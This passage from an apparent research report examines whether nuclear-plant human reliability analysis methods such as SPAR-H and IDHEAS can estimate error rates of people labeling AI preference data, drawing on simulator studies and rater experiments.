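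Small differences in timing mattered just as much. For the hardest task, some teams used a formula that links the time available to the chance of failure. Changing one time estimate between seven and nine minutes moved the estimated chance of failure between 0.01 and 1. Teams also got different impressions from interviewing trainers. One ASEP team believed that the crews' experience would help them with the hardest task, while the other believed that the crews' training was inadequate.

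Teams that did more work did not reliably make better predictions. The SPAR-H team with the more detailed account of how crews might fail produced estimates that barely distinguished hard tasks from easy ones. Two teams used ATHEANA, a method in which analysts search for situations that lead people into error. One spent 250 hours and the other 90, but the team that spent longer was more optimistic about the two hardest tasks, which nearly all the crews failed.

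Feedback helped in at least one case. After the ATHEANA team in the Halden study saw how the crews handled the tube ruptures, its predictions for the feedwater accidents matched the results very closely. Local data may therefore be more useful than a more elaborate method, although this was only one team, and the feedwater accidents were different from the ones it had seen.

### PSFs that overlap or occur together

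The disagreement over the misleading instrument reflects a wider problem with PSFs. Their definitions overlap, so analysts can put the same difficulty under different headings or count it twice. In one of the Halden methods, the "mental load" PSF covered both stress and the complexity of the situation, so a high rating did not show whether the crew needed calmer conditions or a simpler task.

Analysts can also predict that PSFs occur together when they do not. The Korean team in the Halden study tended to predict time pressure, stress and difficult actions as a group, but the NRC did not typically observe them together in the crews. If an analyst multiplies the three effects, a single belief that the situation is bad is counted three times.

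Multipliers estimated from work records can be wrong when conditions tend to occur together. Suppose raters get 10% of easy comparisons and 30% of hard ones wrong at any time of day. If 80% of the morning's comparisons are easy but only 20% of the evening's are, the error rate will be 14% in the morning and 26% in the evening. Evening work will seem to multiply errors by about 1.9, although the hour has no effect. An analyst who then multiplies by a separate factor for difficulty will count difficulty twice. Assigning comparisons to raters and hours at random would prevent this.

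### IDHEAS-DATA

After the Halden study, the NRC and the US power industry's research institute began developing IDHEAS, partly to reduce the disagreement between analysts. Its database, IDHEAS-DATA, draws on laboratory experiments, simulators and records of real operations. The NRC released the final edition, *The Integrated Human Event Analysis System* (2025), in January and *A Human Error Handbook and Verification of IDHEAS-DATA* (2025) that July. Both are research letters, which do not count as regulatory guidance.

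The NRC needs a common way to sort findings from such different settings before it can use them. *Use of IDHEAS General Methodology to Incorporate Human Performance Data* (Xing and Chang, 2018) describes a framework built around the same five functions as IDHEAS-ECA's failure modes. The NRC can then use an experiment on missed signals to inform an estimate for missed alarms, even if the participants had never been in a control room.

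A weight is a ratio of two error rates, so it could come from an experiment in which students did a simple task. The hope is that the ratio will hold in other settings even though the error rates do not.

Weights from tasks that people seldom get wrong are an uncertain guide to difficult comparisons, which raters may often get wrong. A condition that triples a 2% error rate cannot triple a 40% one, because the result would exceed 100%. SPAR-H's correction multiplies the odds of error instead. The multiplier that takes 2% to 6% would take 40% to about 68%, but only an experiment could show whether people behave that way.

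Besides using placeholder weights of 1.1 and 1.2, the database draws much of its data from trained operators at conventional reactors. That data may not apply to newer reactors with more automation, and is even less likely to apply to people comparing chatbot answers at home. The two simulator studies predate IDHEAS-ECA, so they cannot show whether analysts using better data agree more often or predict more accurately.

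### Ranking tasks and finding causes

Defenders of HRA reply that a plant can improve its safety without exact probabilities if it knows which tasks are most likely to go wrong and why. The NRC concluded from the Halden study that HRA can predict how crews will perform, and attributed the failures more to inconsistent results than to a basic flaw in the methods. Forester and colleagues treat ranking as one of HRA's main purposes, because a wrong order would direct money and attention to the wrong problems.

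The evidence supports this defense fairly well for ranking tasks. Taken together, the teams' predictions in both studies mostly followed task difficulty, at least when the differences were large. Individual teams were less reliable, and some gave nearly the same probability of failure to tasks that no crew failed and tasks that most crews failed.

Analysts had more mixed success in identifying the causes of errors. Teams in the US study sometimes reached similar totals for different reasons. For one task, an ASEP team attributed nearly all the risk to mistakes in carrying out the response, while the other team gave much more weight to diagnosis. An engineer using the first analysis might change the controls, while one using the second might change the training. In other cases, analysts correctly identified the procedures as a problem but blamed their format, such as the use of "not" and "and/or",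 when the crews had struggled with the content and order of the steps.

Analysts predicted crew behavior better when they began by asking how a crew could fail, instead of rating a fixed list of PSFs. Teams using ATHEANA and the French method MERMOS wrote short accounts of possible failures, and in the Halden study these often matched what the crews later did on the harder tasks. The accounts did not consistently lead to better probabilities, but they could still help a rating project decide what to fix. For example, an account such as "The rater checks the first paragraph and assumes the rest is equally accurate" suggests a change to the task, while a high score for complexity does not.

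### How accurate predictions would need to be for rating

For rating, a prediction that is accurate only to within a factor of two is often too coarse. In the earlier example, five independent raters who each erred 20% of the time produced a wrong majority in about 6% of comparisons. At an error rate of 10%, the figure is under 1%, and at 40% it is about 32%. A company with a predicted error rate of 20% therefore could not determine whether five raters are enough.

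Counting errors directly can give a more precise estimate than HRA at little cost. If raters get 40 of 200 comparisons with known answers wrong, the 95% range for their error rate is about 15% to 26%. No HRA method has come close to that precision in the simulator studies. The range would be somewhat wider if a few raters made most of the comparisons, because one person's mistakes tend to be similar.

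Measuring the effect of a working condition takes more labels. A company needs about 80 comparisons with the condition and 80 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 20% to 40% at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a rise from 20% to 25%, it needs about 1,100 of each. At one to ten dollars per label, the larger experiment would cost $2,200 to $22,000, which is affordable for one condition. But the 20 PSFs in IDHEAS form 190 pairs, and few companies would pay to test them all.

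HRA could help choose which conditions to test. Its probabilities could be wrong by a factor of five and still be useful for this, as long as the conditions ranked near the top caused the most errors. A company could check this as the NRC did at Halden, by having analysts rank several proposed changes before the experiment and hiding the ranking from the people who count the errors. The analysts' ranking would also need to be more accurate than one from a simpler method, such as asking experienced raters what makes their work difficult.

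Errors can't be counted on comparisons where nobody knows the right answer, and these often most need a human judge. A company would have to extrapolate their error rates from easier comparisons. If analysts are as optimistic about hard comparisons as they were about hard tasks in the simulators, their error estimates will be too low.

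## A preference comparison analyzed as a human reliability task

The NRC has analysts define failure for a nuclear plant task by writing down the outcome that counts as success, the consequence of failing, the signal that starts the task and the point at which it ends. It wants precision because small differences in these details can give two similar-looking tasks different error probabilities. Preference labels have no agreed definition of failure like this.

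### Four ways to define a wrong label

Suppose a user asks for a short program that removes duplicate names from a list and keeps the remaining names in their original order. Answer A does this in a few plain lines. Answer B is longer and better explained, but it puts the names into a set, a data structure that can scramble their order. A rater chooses B.

The simplest way to decide whether the rater made an error is to compare the label with a known answer. If someone runs both programs on a test list and B's names come out in the wrong order, the label is wrong. This method is the closest to a success criterion in a power plant, because two people who run the test will reach the same verdict. But it applies only to the behavior being tested. If both programs had kept the order, the test would not have shown which was better, and the rater would still have had to choose.

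Where no test exists, a company can compare the label with experts' judgment. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports using a team of six experts to grade role-play data and accepting a grade only if at least two agreed. Experts can judge many things that cannot be tested, but they may share a misconception. On questions of taste, their agreement may show only that they have similar tastes.

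A company can also show the rater the same pair again after a few weeks and count an error if the rater rejects the original choice. This catches misclicks and misreadings without imposing anyone else's taste, but it misses any mistake the rater repeats. A rater who does not know that a set discards the order of its items will choose B both times, so the company will not count the error.

The most demanding definition counts a choice as an error if the rater would reverse it after reflection, with enough time and all the relevant facts. A rater who learned that B scrambles the names would probably switch to A, so choosing B was an error even if the rater would choose B again tomorrow. The rater's considered judgment is close to what developers want from a label, and using it as the standard lets two raters differ in taste without either being wrong. But nobody can observe that judgment directly.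 A company could approximate it by giving raters the test results and more time, then seeing which labels change, but it would have to decide how much time and information is enough.

The choice of definition can reverse a finding about what causes errors. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) analyzed a dataset in which four annotators labeled 500 pairs of sentences according to whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each label in writing. Two months later, the annotators reviewed all the labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them.

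Chew and colleagues first counted a label as an error if it differed from the consensus. By this measure, ambiguity multiplied the odds of error by nine, raising a typical annotator's error rate from about 6% to about 35%. When they instead counted only labels that the annotator later rejected, the error rate was about 6% for ambiguous pairs and 8% for the others. Annotators apparently still found their own readings of ambiguous sentences coherent when other people disagreed.

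A weight in HRA is one error rate divided by another. Ambiguity would have a weight of about 6 under the consensus definition of error and 0.7 under the self-review definition. The 6 is probably too high, because the researchers identified ambiguous pairs from patterns in the labels, which partly builds in a link between ambiguity and disagreement. The 0.7 comes from only four people, who differed greatly in how often they rejected their own work.

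### Labels that record no preference

Asking raters to review their own labels assumes that they had a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that raters often have none. They draw on sixty years of survey research, starting with a 1964 study in which the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues, the answers were close to random. Later researchers concluded that people without an opinion often answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Raters are in a similar position when they must pick a response.

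Ghafouri and colleagues sort labels into four kinds:

- A non-attitude comes from someone who has no preference at all.
- A constructed preference is one that the rater forms on the spot from whatever stands out, so it may change with the wording.
- A measurement artifact results from a fault in the process, such as a confusing task or careless reading.
- A genuine preference reflects the rater's own values or tastes.

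Their evidence comes from two datasets of scores from 0 to 100. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies, and some scored an identical reply more than once. One rater gave 10, 50 and 100 to the same reply to "Hello", a greeting and an offer of help. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers classified 44 cases in which a rater's scores for identical content differed by at least 15 points. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four artifacts and one a genuine but unsettled preference.

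These figures do not show how common non-attitudes are among all labels, because the researchers selected the 44 cases for their inconsistency. The classification is also partly circular. Ghafouri and colleagues call an inconsistent response a non-attitude when the content offers no plausible basis for a preference, so inconsistent scores for a greeting will nearly always count as non-attitudes.

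In PluriHarms, people scored how harmful requests to an AI system were. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a request for much the same thing in different technical language. When people scored two requests that the researchers considered equivalent, the two scores differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time.

The more consistent half of the raters scored the requests about 13 points more harmful on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests. If inconsistency were only random error, removing those raters would not shift the average. But part of the pattern could come from the scale, because a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would improve a reward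 model.

The raters may have been inconsistent because they were not paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, and that it varies with the wording and type of content. Neither finding rules out inattention, since a person can pass a few checks and still skim other items, and people may well read a greeting less carefully than a political question.

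The right explanation matters for HRA because the remedies differ. More time or a better screen might help a rater who is not reading carefully, but neither can help anyone choose correctly between two equally good greetings. In that case, an option to skip the comparison could help. Of the four kinds of label, only measurement artifacts are clearly errors in the HRA sense. For example, one rater gave a chatbot reply that merely repeated the user's message a score of 1 on one occasion and 47 on another. The rater probably did not read the reply properly when scoring it 47.

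This argument applies less to the two programs than to greetings or political questions. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, and their evidence comes from scores for single items rather than from choices between two responses.

### Separating noise from real disagreement

Disagreement between raters could come from mistakes, guesses or real differences in what they want, and the rate of disagreement does not distinguish between these. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), online participants repeated 1,000 comparisons from an Anthropic dataset, and their choices matched the original labels 59% of the time. Any two raters would agree about that often if every comparison split raters 71% to 29%, but several very different situations could produce such a split.

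Saravanan, Salla and Kota proved in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) that no number of anonymous forced choices can distinguish these situations. To distinguish them, a company also needs repeat labels from the same raters and labels from a version of the task that lets raters decline to choose. The table shows what these data would reveal about a 71–29 split in favor of A.

| Cause of the split | Two raters disagree | A rater contradicts their own earlier label | Raters decline to choose, if allowed |
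|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers A but picks B by mistake 29% of the time | 41% | 41% | 0% |
| 71% firmly prefer A and 29% firmly prefer B | 41% | 0% | 0% |
| 42% firmly prefer A and 58% have no preference, so they guess | 41% | 29% | 58% |
| 71% notice a flaw in B and 29% miss it every time | 41% | 0% | 0% |

The calculation compares disagreement between raters with disagreement within the same rater:

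D_between − D_within = τ / 2

Saravanan and colleagues use τ to measure persistent disagreement. They count a choice of A as 1 and a choice of B as −1, average each rater's choices over imagined repetitions of the same comparison, and calculate the variance of those averages across raters. If everyone makes random mistakes at the same rate, the averages are identical and τ is 0. It is about 0.82 when there are firm preferences on both sides and about 0.24 when 58% of raters guess.

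The proof assumes that raters without a preference are equally likely to pick either answer, and that their second choice does not depend on remembering the first. Real raters might favor the longer answer when they have no preference, or repeat a choice they remember. Saravanan and colleagues tested the method only on simulated data.

A more serious difficulty for HRA is that raters who always miss a flaw produce the same figures as raters who firmly prefer B. Repeat labels can identify random error, but they cannot distinguish a persistent mistake from a preference. Saravanan and colleagues do not assume that persistent disagreement is always legitimate.

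Filtering out contradictory labels has the same limitation. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* treats logical inconsistencies as errors to remove and other variation in judgment as real ambiguity to keep. A rater who misses the same flaw every time is consistent, so the filter would keep those labels. To detect that kind of mistake, a company needs evidence from outside the labels, such as a test of the program.

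### Rating tasks that suit HRA

Whether such evidence exists depends on the task. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) use an older classification of labeling tasks to decide when disagreement is noise. Tasks with manifest content have observable answers, such as how many times a name appears in a document. Tasks with latent patterns have clear guidelines but allow some reasonable disagreement, as when an image is ambiguous. In projective tasks, such as identifying sexist language, people must draw on their own experience and beliefs.

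HRA suits manifest content best because any departure from the correct answer is a failure. With latent patterns, an analyst can apply it only to the cases that the guidelines settle. In projective tasks, HRA can cover only slips, such as clicking the wrong button or misreading a sentence.

A company cannot make a projective task suitable just by writing stricter rules. Kraus and Kroll describe how UCLA researchers tried to classify television programs by level of violence, with a strong focus on annotator agreement. The annotators agreed, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same violence category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The annotators' error rate would have been low when measured against the written rules, but few viewers would have accepted the result.

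Many preference comparisons combine questions of fact and taste. One answer may be more accurate and the other friendlier, but the rater has to give a single label. An analyst can define failure narrowly, for example as choosing an answer with a serious factual flaw over one without such a flaw. HRA then covers only pairs in which one answer has such a flaw and the other doesn't, and the company would have to study differences of style another way.

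### One comparison, step by step

The HRA specialists Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024) briefly mention this kind of application in *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*. They doubt that industries with a risk of major accidents would use systems that learn over time from human feedback, because learning by trial and error is too dangerous there, but they add that analyzing the reliability of the human trainer "could in itself be interesting".

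In the example of comparing the two programs, the task starts when the pair appears on the screen and ends when the rater submits a label. Success means finding the flaw in B, understanding that it matters, and choosing A for that reason. Raters in this example have ample time, so the chance of running out is zero.

The NRC advises analysts to start by treating the whole action as one critical task, and to divide it only if conditions differ between its parts. Conditions are the same throughout a preference comparison, so it is a single critical task, which can fail in three ways. The probabilities and weights in the next table come from IDHEAS-ECA, and the entries use the NRC's codes.

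| What the rater does | Failure mode | Entry in the NRC's tables | Base probability | With ambiguous guidelines (PG4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads both answers and finds the flaw | Detection | Moderately complex detection that requires comparison (C2) | 0.001 | × 1.5 = 0.0015 |
| Understands the flaw and its importance | Understanding | Three relations to combine (C12) | 0.045 | × 5 = 0.225 |
| Weighs the flaw against B's better explanation and chooses | Decision-making | Combining a few cues (C21) | 0.0045 | × 5 = 0.0225 |

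The three relations are between the user's request and the code, between the code and its output, and between the output and what the user needs. The rater has to hold all three in mind to see that B fails. Familiarity and missing information add nothing, assuming the rater does such comparisons routinely and everything needed is on the screen. A slip in clicking the chosen button would add only the minimum of 0.0001, which is too small to affect the result.

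The analyst combines the failure modes as separate ways of failing. With clear guidelines, the chance of failure is about 5%:

1 − 0.999 × 0.955 × 0.9955 ≈ 0.05

Now suppose the guidelines tell raters to choose the more "helpful" answer, without explaining whether a correct program matters more than a clear explanation. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive or easy to act on. Applying the weights for ambiguous guidelines raises the chance of failure to about 24%:

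1 − 0.9985 × 0.775 × 0.9775 ≈ 0.24

Most of the increase comes from understanding, and part of that contribution is hard to justify. Vague guidelines could easily leave a rater unsure how much the scrambled names matter, but they should not affect whether the rater knows that a set loses its order. IDHEAS-ECA applies the weight of 5 to both problems because it treats understanding as a single failure mode.

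A rater who misses the flaw may still choose A, so not every failure of this kind produces a wrong label. If raters who miss the flaw guess, about half of the failures give a wrong label, which makes about 2.5% of labels wrong with clear guidelines and 12% with ambiguous ones. In this example, though, they have good reason to choose B, because it has the better explanation. If 90% of them did so, about 22% of labels would be wrong under the ambiguous guidelines. The actual percentage who choose B would have to come from a study of raters.

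### How the analyst's choices change the result

These figures are an illustration, not an estimate of how often real raters fail. The data behind them come largely from trained people who checked their work. The NRC considers it feasible to use IDHEAS-ECA outside nuclear power, but choosing entries for a preference comparison takes judgment, and another analyst could reasonably choose differently.

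The entry for detection is the easiest to dispute. Nothing on the screen draws attention to the faulty line, so an analyst could choose the entry for cues that are not obvious and that people must actively search for (C5). Its probability is 0.05, 50 times as high as that of the original entry. With clear guidelines, this change raises the overall chance of failure from 5% to about 10%.

The study by de Langis and colleagues suggests that 0.001 is too optimistic for at least some raters. They blurred the text on the screen so that the 300 participants had to move a mouse over the words to read them, and recorded where each pointer went. Participants often chose before they had finished reading. They skipped more words toward the end of a response, especially in the one they rejected. Such readers could easily miss a flaw in the last few lines. But the study did not measure missed flaws, and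 people may read differently when they have to uncover the text with a mouse. The participants were online workers earning $3 for a tutorial and ten comparisons, so specialist raters might read more thoroughly.

An analyst also cannot assume that raters check their work as the people whose performance underlies the NRC's figures did. Participants returned to some part of the text in only 54% of comparisons, and to the response they eventually chose in only 38%. The NRC's tables have an entry for missing or ineffective peer checking and supervision (WP2), which multiplies the chance of a detection failure by 10 and the chances of the other two kinds by 1.1. The next table shows how this and other changes affect the overall chance of failure.

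| Change to the analysis | Clear guidelines | Ambiguous guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 24% |
| Two relations to combine instead of three | 2.5% | 12% |
| Four relations instead of three | 10% | 51% |
| Rater must search for the flaw | 10% | 30% |
| Nobody checks the rater's work | 6% | 26% |
| Rater must search and nobody checks | 53% | 64% |

The lack of checking hardly matters when the flaw is easy to find, because a weight of 10 raises the probability of missing it only from 0.001 to 0.01. When the rater must search for the flaw, the same weight raises that probability from 0.05 to 0.5. An analyst who made both changes would conclude that raters fail about half the time, even with clear guidelines.

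The number of relations is also uncertain. The NRC counts only relations that a person cannot group together. An experienced programmer might recognize "a set loses the order" as a single familiar fact and have two relations left to combine, while a beginner might have to combine four. The right number depends on the rater as well as the task. When the guidelines are ambiguous, each additional relation in the table roughly doubles the estimate.

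The effect of the ambiguous guidelines depends on where the analyst records it. The tables also list ambiguity as a form of task complexity, with a probability of 0.01 each for detection (C4) and decision-making (C23). Using these entries in place of C2 and C21, and leaving out the weights for ambiguous guidelines, gives a total of about 6% instead of 24%. The NRC's advice favors the lower figure, because it tells analysts to avoid double-counting by assessing complexity first and then leaving out any other PSF that describes the same difficulty. But an analyst could argue that unclear instructions are a different problem from a complex task.

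These choices also affect which remedy looks best. In the original analysis, failures of understanding account for about 90% of the total, so showing raters what each program outputs would help most. If raters must search for the flaw and nobody checks their work, missed flaws become the main problem, and a second reader or a tool that highlights suspicious lines would help more.

A company could find out which analysis is closer by following up with raters who chose B. Those who switch to A when someone points out the faulty line probably missed it. Those who switch only after seeing the scrambled output probably saw the line but did not understand its effect. Raters who still choose B after seeing the output may have read the guidelines differently, or they may prefer a well-explained program that they can fix themselves.

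## Experiments on time pressure, difficulty and interface design

Worse working conditions usually increase raters' errors, as HRA predicts, but by less than most of its multipliers imply. In the experiments that give usable error rates, worse conditions raised the rate by about 10% to 60%. Many of the closest HRA multipliers are 2 or more, a rise of at least 100%, and one is 10. This is partly because raters already get 20% to 40% of these judgments wrong, which leaves little room for the rate to rise.

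### Time limits

Good evidence on time limits comes from people judging news rather than AI outputs. Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022), in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, asked people whether headlines were true, with or without time pressure. Time pressure made people worse at telling true headlines from false ones, but it did not make them more likely to answer "true" or "false" overall.

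*AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment* reports a similar result. Participants rated how likely headlines were to be true on a scale from 1 to 5. True headlines scored 1.09 points higher than false ones without a time limit and 0.82 points higher with one. The limit had no clear effect on ratings overall.

The gap between average ratings can be roughly converted into an error rate. The conversion assumes that the ratings of true and false headlines form two overlapping bell curves, each with a standard deviation of about 1.1, close to what the experiment recorded. It counts a headline as misjudged if its rating falls on the wrong side of the midpoint between the two averages. The error rate is then about 32% without a time limit and 36% with one.

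If preference comparisons work the same way, hurried mistakes are mostly random error, and averaging several labels would reduce them. The headline experiments don't show whether this is so, because a hurried rater with no bias toward answering "true" might still favor the longer or more confident of two responses. Time pressure could also increase error more for AI outputs than for headlines, because people judge a one-line headline largely from what they already know, while raters comparing two long responses under a tight time limit leave some of the text unread.

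*Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, by Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues, reports "unexpected benefits" from limiting the time crowd workers had to judge whether a document was relevant to a search. A skim is often enough to judge relevance, so a limit may do little harm and may keep workers' attention on the task. SPAR-H cannot represent such a benefit, because a longer deadline can only lower the estimated probability of error. A skim would be less adequate for finding a flaw near the end of a program, so the same limit could do harm there.

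### Pay and pace

Even without a deadline, pay can make raters hurry. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of methods for measuring agreement between annotators, notes that flat fees are common although completion times vary widely, which leaves some workers with very low hourly pay. Companies can also misjudge how long a task takes. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), an experiment on AI-suggested labels, the recommended time was 20 to 30 minutes, but crowd workers took 35 on average. If a company sets its fee for 25 minutes of work, a rater who takes 35 earns 29% less per hour than the company intended. The rater can make up the difference only by working faster, and difficult comparisons reduce hourly pay the most because they take the longest.

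According to *Counting on Consensus*, bonuses for good performance can improve accuracy, depending on how difficult the task is and how clear the criteria are. Such bonuses are hard to apply to preference labels, because a company can reward accuracy directly only on comparisons with known answers. If it rewards agreement with other raters, a rater who notices a flaw that most people miss will lose money by reporting it. The review recommends fair hourly rates based on observed completion times, more pay for complex items, and no excessive time caps.

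Pay is not one of SPAR-H's eight PSFs or IDHEAS-ECA's 20, so an analyst would have to record its effect as hurry. The NRC has two weights for hurry. The first, for a sense of urgency, doubles failures of detection and understanding but raises failures of decision-making by only 15%. The second, for people so rushed that they stop checking their own work, raises detection failures tenfold and doubles the other two kinds. The second weight could fit raters paid per item, but the nuclear data can't show how many of them stop checking. A company could find out by randomly assigning raters to hourly or per-item pay and counting their errors on comparisons with known answers.

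### Difficult comparisons

A comparison can be difficult because the two responses are nearly equal in quality, because they are long, or because the rater lacks the necessary knowledge.

The usual models assume that raters come close to guessing when two responses are nearly equal in quality. In *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) simulated raters with the Bradley-Terry formula, multiplying the difference in quality by β, which sets how reliably a rater picks the better response. At β = 3, a simulated rater is wrong 18% of the time when the qualities differ by 0.5, and 43% of the time when they differ by 0.1. The error rate approaches its maximum of 50% as the difference shrinks to zero. This is an assumption about raters, not a finding, but it shows why no single multiplier on the error rate can describe the effect of a small difference in quality.

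*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, shows how difficulty affects human fact-checkers. In the study, 475 online workers checked 1,918 sentences from responses by Gemini, Google's AI model. Each sentence had a reference label from high-quality human raters. An AI fact-checker with a search engine also judged each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of those verdicts that agreed.

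On the 280 sentences where this confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was wrong 39.5% of the time, compared with about 8% on the rest. The majority vote of the human raters was wrong on 28.7% of the same 280 and about 18% of the others. The AI's error rate was therefore about five times as high on the low-confidence sentences, while the human rate was only 1.6 times as high. The researchers did not manipulate difficulty, and the two sets of sentences may differ in other ways, but the result suggests that an AI's confidence is a poor measure of difficulty for people.

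Length is harder to study because it can mislead raters as well as tire them. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated answers from several language models relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, but the study did not vary length by itself. Shi and colleagues tried to keep length from influencing their results by excluding pairs of responses that differed by more than 30 words. A direct test would pad one response without changing its content, then count how many raters switch to it. HRA would treat the extra text as a load on the reader and predict more errors, but not that those errors would favor the padded response.

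Raters seem to become more accurate as they gain experience. In the first round of fact-checking by Jain and colleagues, individual raters working without AI help were wrong 24.9% of the time. In a later round, when the same pool of workers had more practice, the figure was 17.3%. But practice may not explain all of the improvement, since less accurate workers could have dropped out between rounds. The workers also slowed down, from about 25 ratings an hour in the first round to an average of 13 across the later round's experiments, and the extra time spent on each sentence could have made them more accurate even if they had learned nothing.

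Practice checking hundreds of sentences can teach a rater where to look for evidence, but not the expertise needed to judge a chemical synthesis or a legal contract.

### The rating screen

A better display can reduce errors in preference labels, though labeling takes somewhat longer. Shi and colleagues designed DxHF, an interface that uses GPT-4 to break each response into short claims with one piece of information each. It fades claims that are less relevant to the user's question and draws lines between similar claims in the two responses. The rater can still read the full original text on the screen.

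The researchers tested the DxHF screen on 160 online participants. Each participant chose the more helpful of two responses in ten comparisons, five with DxHF and five with a screen that showed the responses as plain text. Their choices matched the reference labels 61.6% of the time with plain text and 66.3% with DxHF. The improvement grew to 6.4 percentage points when the researchers excluded participants who were completely certain of their answers.

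Participants took 18 seconds longer on average with DxHF, so some of the improvement might come from the extra time rather than the display. A third group that used plain text but had to wait 18 seconds before answering would help separate the two effects. The experiment also used only ten pairs of responses, so it provides better evidence about differences between people than about differences between tasks.

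The reference labels were crowd workers' preferences from an Anthropic dataset, so a mismatch is not necessarily a mistake. De Langis and colleagues found a similar match rate, 59%, when they had people repeat comparisons from an Anthropic dataset. Two careful readers can disagree about which of two answers is more helpful, whatever the interface.

Some participants found DxHF distracting on simple questions. Shi and colleagues also consider it a poor fit for rating tone, style or coherence, which readers judge from the whole text. A rating project could therefore show plain text by default and add a button that opens the claims, like the one in DxHF.

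### Response order, unsure raters and instructions

Small interface features unrelated to response quality can affect labels. For example, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Lambert's textbook, says that users can think a reasoning model is less intelligent if it replies too fast.

The order of the responses is another such feature. Suppose that in 20% of comparisons raters choose the first response without reading either, and that they judge the rest correctly. If the company shuffles the order, half of those careless choices will be wrong, for an error rate of 10%, but the errors will favor neither response. If the company always puts the newer model's response first, every error will favor the newer model. Shuffling turns a systematic error into a random one, though it does not make raters more careful. An HRA estimate of the probability of a careless choice would be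 the same in both cases.

Rating responses one at a time avoids order effects within a pair, but it is unclear whether it reduces errors. Fact-checkers in the first round of the DeepMind study judged single sentences and were wrong about 25% of the time. Participants in the DxHF study compared whole responses, and with plain text their choices differed from the reference labels 38% of the time. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the first task had factual answers and the second asked which response was more helpful. A fair test would have the same raters judge the same responses in both formats.

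An "unsure" option should help when raters recognize that they are guessing. If raters know which response is better in 70% of comparisons and guess in the rest, 15% of their labels will be wrong. If they mark every guess as "unsure" instead, none of the remaining labels will be wrong, but there will be 30% fewer labels. The option doesn't prevent errors by raters who are confidently mistaken, for example because a well-written answer has misled them.

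Jain and colleagues included a "Can't confidently assess" option, but they asked raters to avoid it and counted it as an error. This is a reasonable way to measure how often raters reach the right answer, but it doesn't show how accurate the other labels would be if raters could use the option freely.

Instructions can change which rule raters follow as well as how well they follow it. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studies tasks where an AI agent makes a series of decisions. A rater could judge the agent by the results it achieved along the way or by the quality of its decisions, and each rule corresponds to a different preference model. Its findings indicate that interface design and other interventions can influence which model people's choices fit. Agreement might therefore improve after a company rewrites its guidelines, even if raters are no better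 at noticing mistakes.

Few controlled experiments appear to have given raters of AI text clear or vague guidelines and then counted errors. HRA gives this PSF large weights. The NRC assigns 2.2 to instructions that lack detail, for every failure mode except coordination between teams, and 17 to instructions that do not match the situation, for understanding and decision-making. A rater who must compare two poems with guidelines that cover only factual questions arguably has instructions of the second kind. Without comparable experiments, it is uncertain whether the effect on labels is anywhere near that size.

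### What raters believe the model can do

Raters' choices can also depend on how capable they think the model is. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a car that can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The short road is better if the car can drive it perfectly. If the car sometimes drifts, a rater who prefers the short road is teaching it to take a route where it could go off the cliff.

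To test whether beliefs affect choices, the researchers used videos from a driving simulator. One group first watched a car obey the traffic laws and overtake safely. A second group watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no introductory video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of videos. Both cars in each pair drove legally, but one was faster and the other more cautious.

People who had seen the crash had a stronger preference for cautious driving than people who had seen the safe car. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.015) but small. A randomly chosen person who saw the crash would have a more cautious average than a randomly chosen person who saw the safe car about 65% of the time, ignoring ties. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no introductory video, so it is unclear whether the crash video, the safe video or both had an effect.

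The analysis also left out a lot of data. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks, and the researchers randomly removed eight of those to leave 46 in each group. They then used only the answers given with extremely high confidence. This reduces noise but makes the result a poor guide to the whole set of labels a company would collect.

Whether a rater's belief about a model leads to error depends on the model. The researchers simulated an agent that crosses a grid and sometimes moves at random. They trained it on labels from simulated raters who assumed different amounts of randomness. The agent usually performed best when the raters' assumption was correct. When half of its moves were random, it scored −7.4 with raters who knew this and −8.5 with raters who expected no random moves. But when 10% of its moves were random, it did better with raters who expected none than with raters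 who assumed the correct rate.

IDHEAS-ECA's entry for a mistaken understanding of how things work is a base probability, not a multiplier, and the driving experiment gives no error rate to compare it with. But the experiment does show the direction of the effect, which the HRA entry does not. Raters who think the model is clumsy will tend to reward caution, and averaging their labels will not remove this bias.

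This effect may be weaker for chatbots, because a chatbot's answer is usually complete when the rater sees it, whereas a driving video stops before the journey ends and the rater has to imagine what the car will do next. AI agents that work through long tasks are more like the car. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling raters about the model's known limitations or showing them its current behavior from time to time during training.

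### Second raters and second looks

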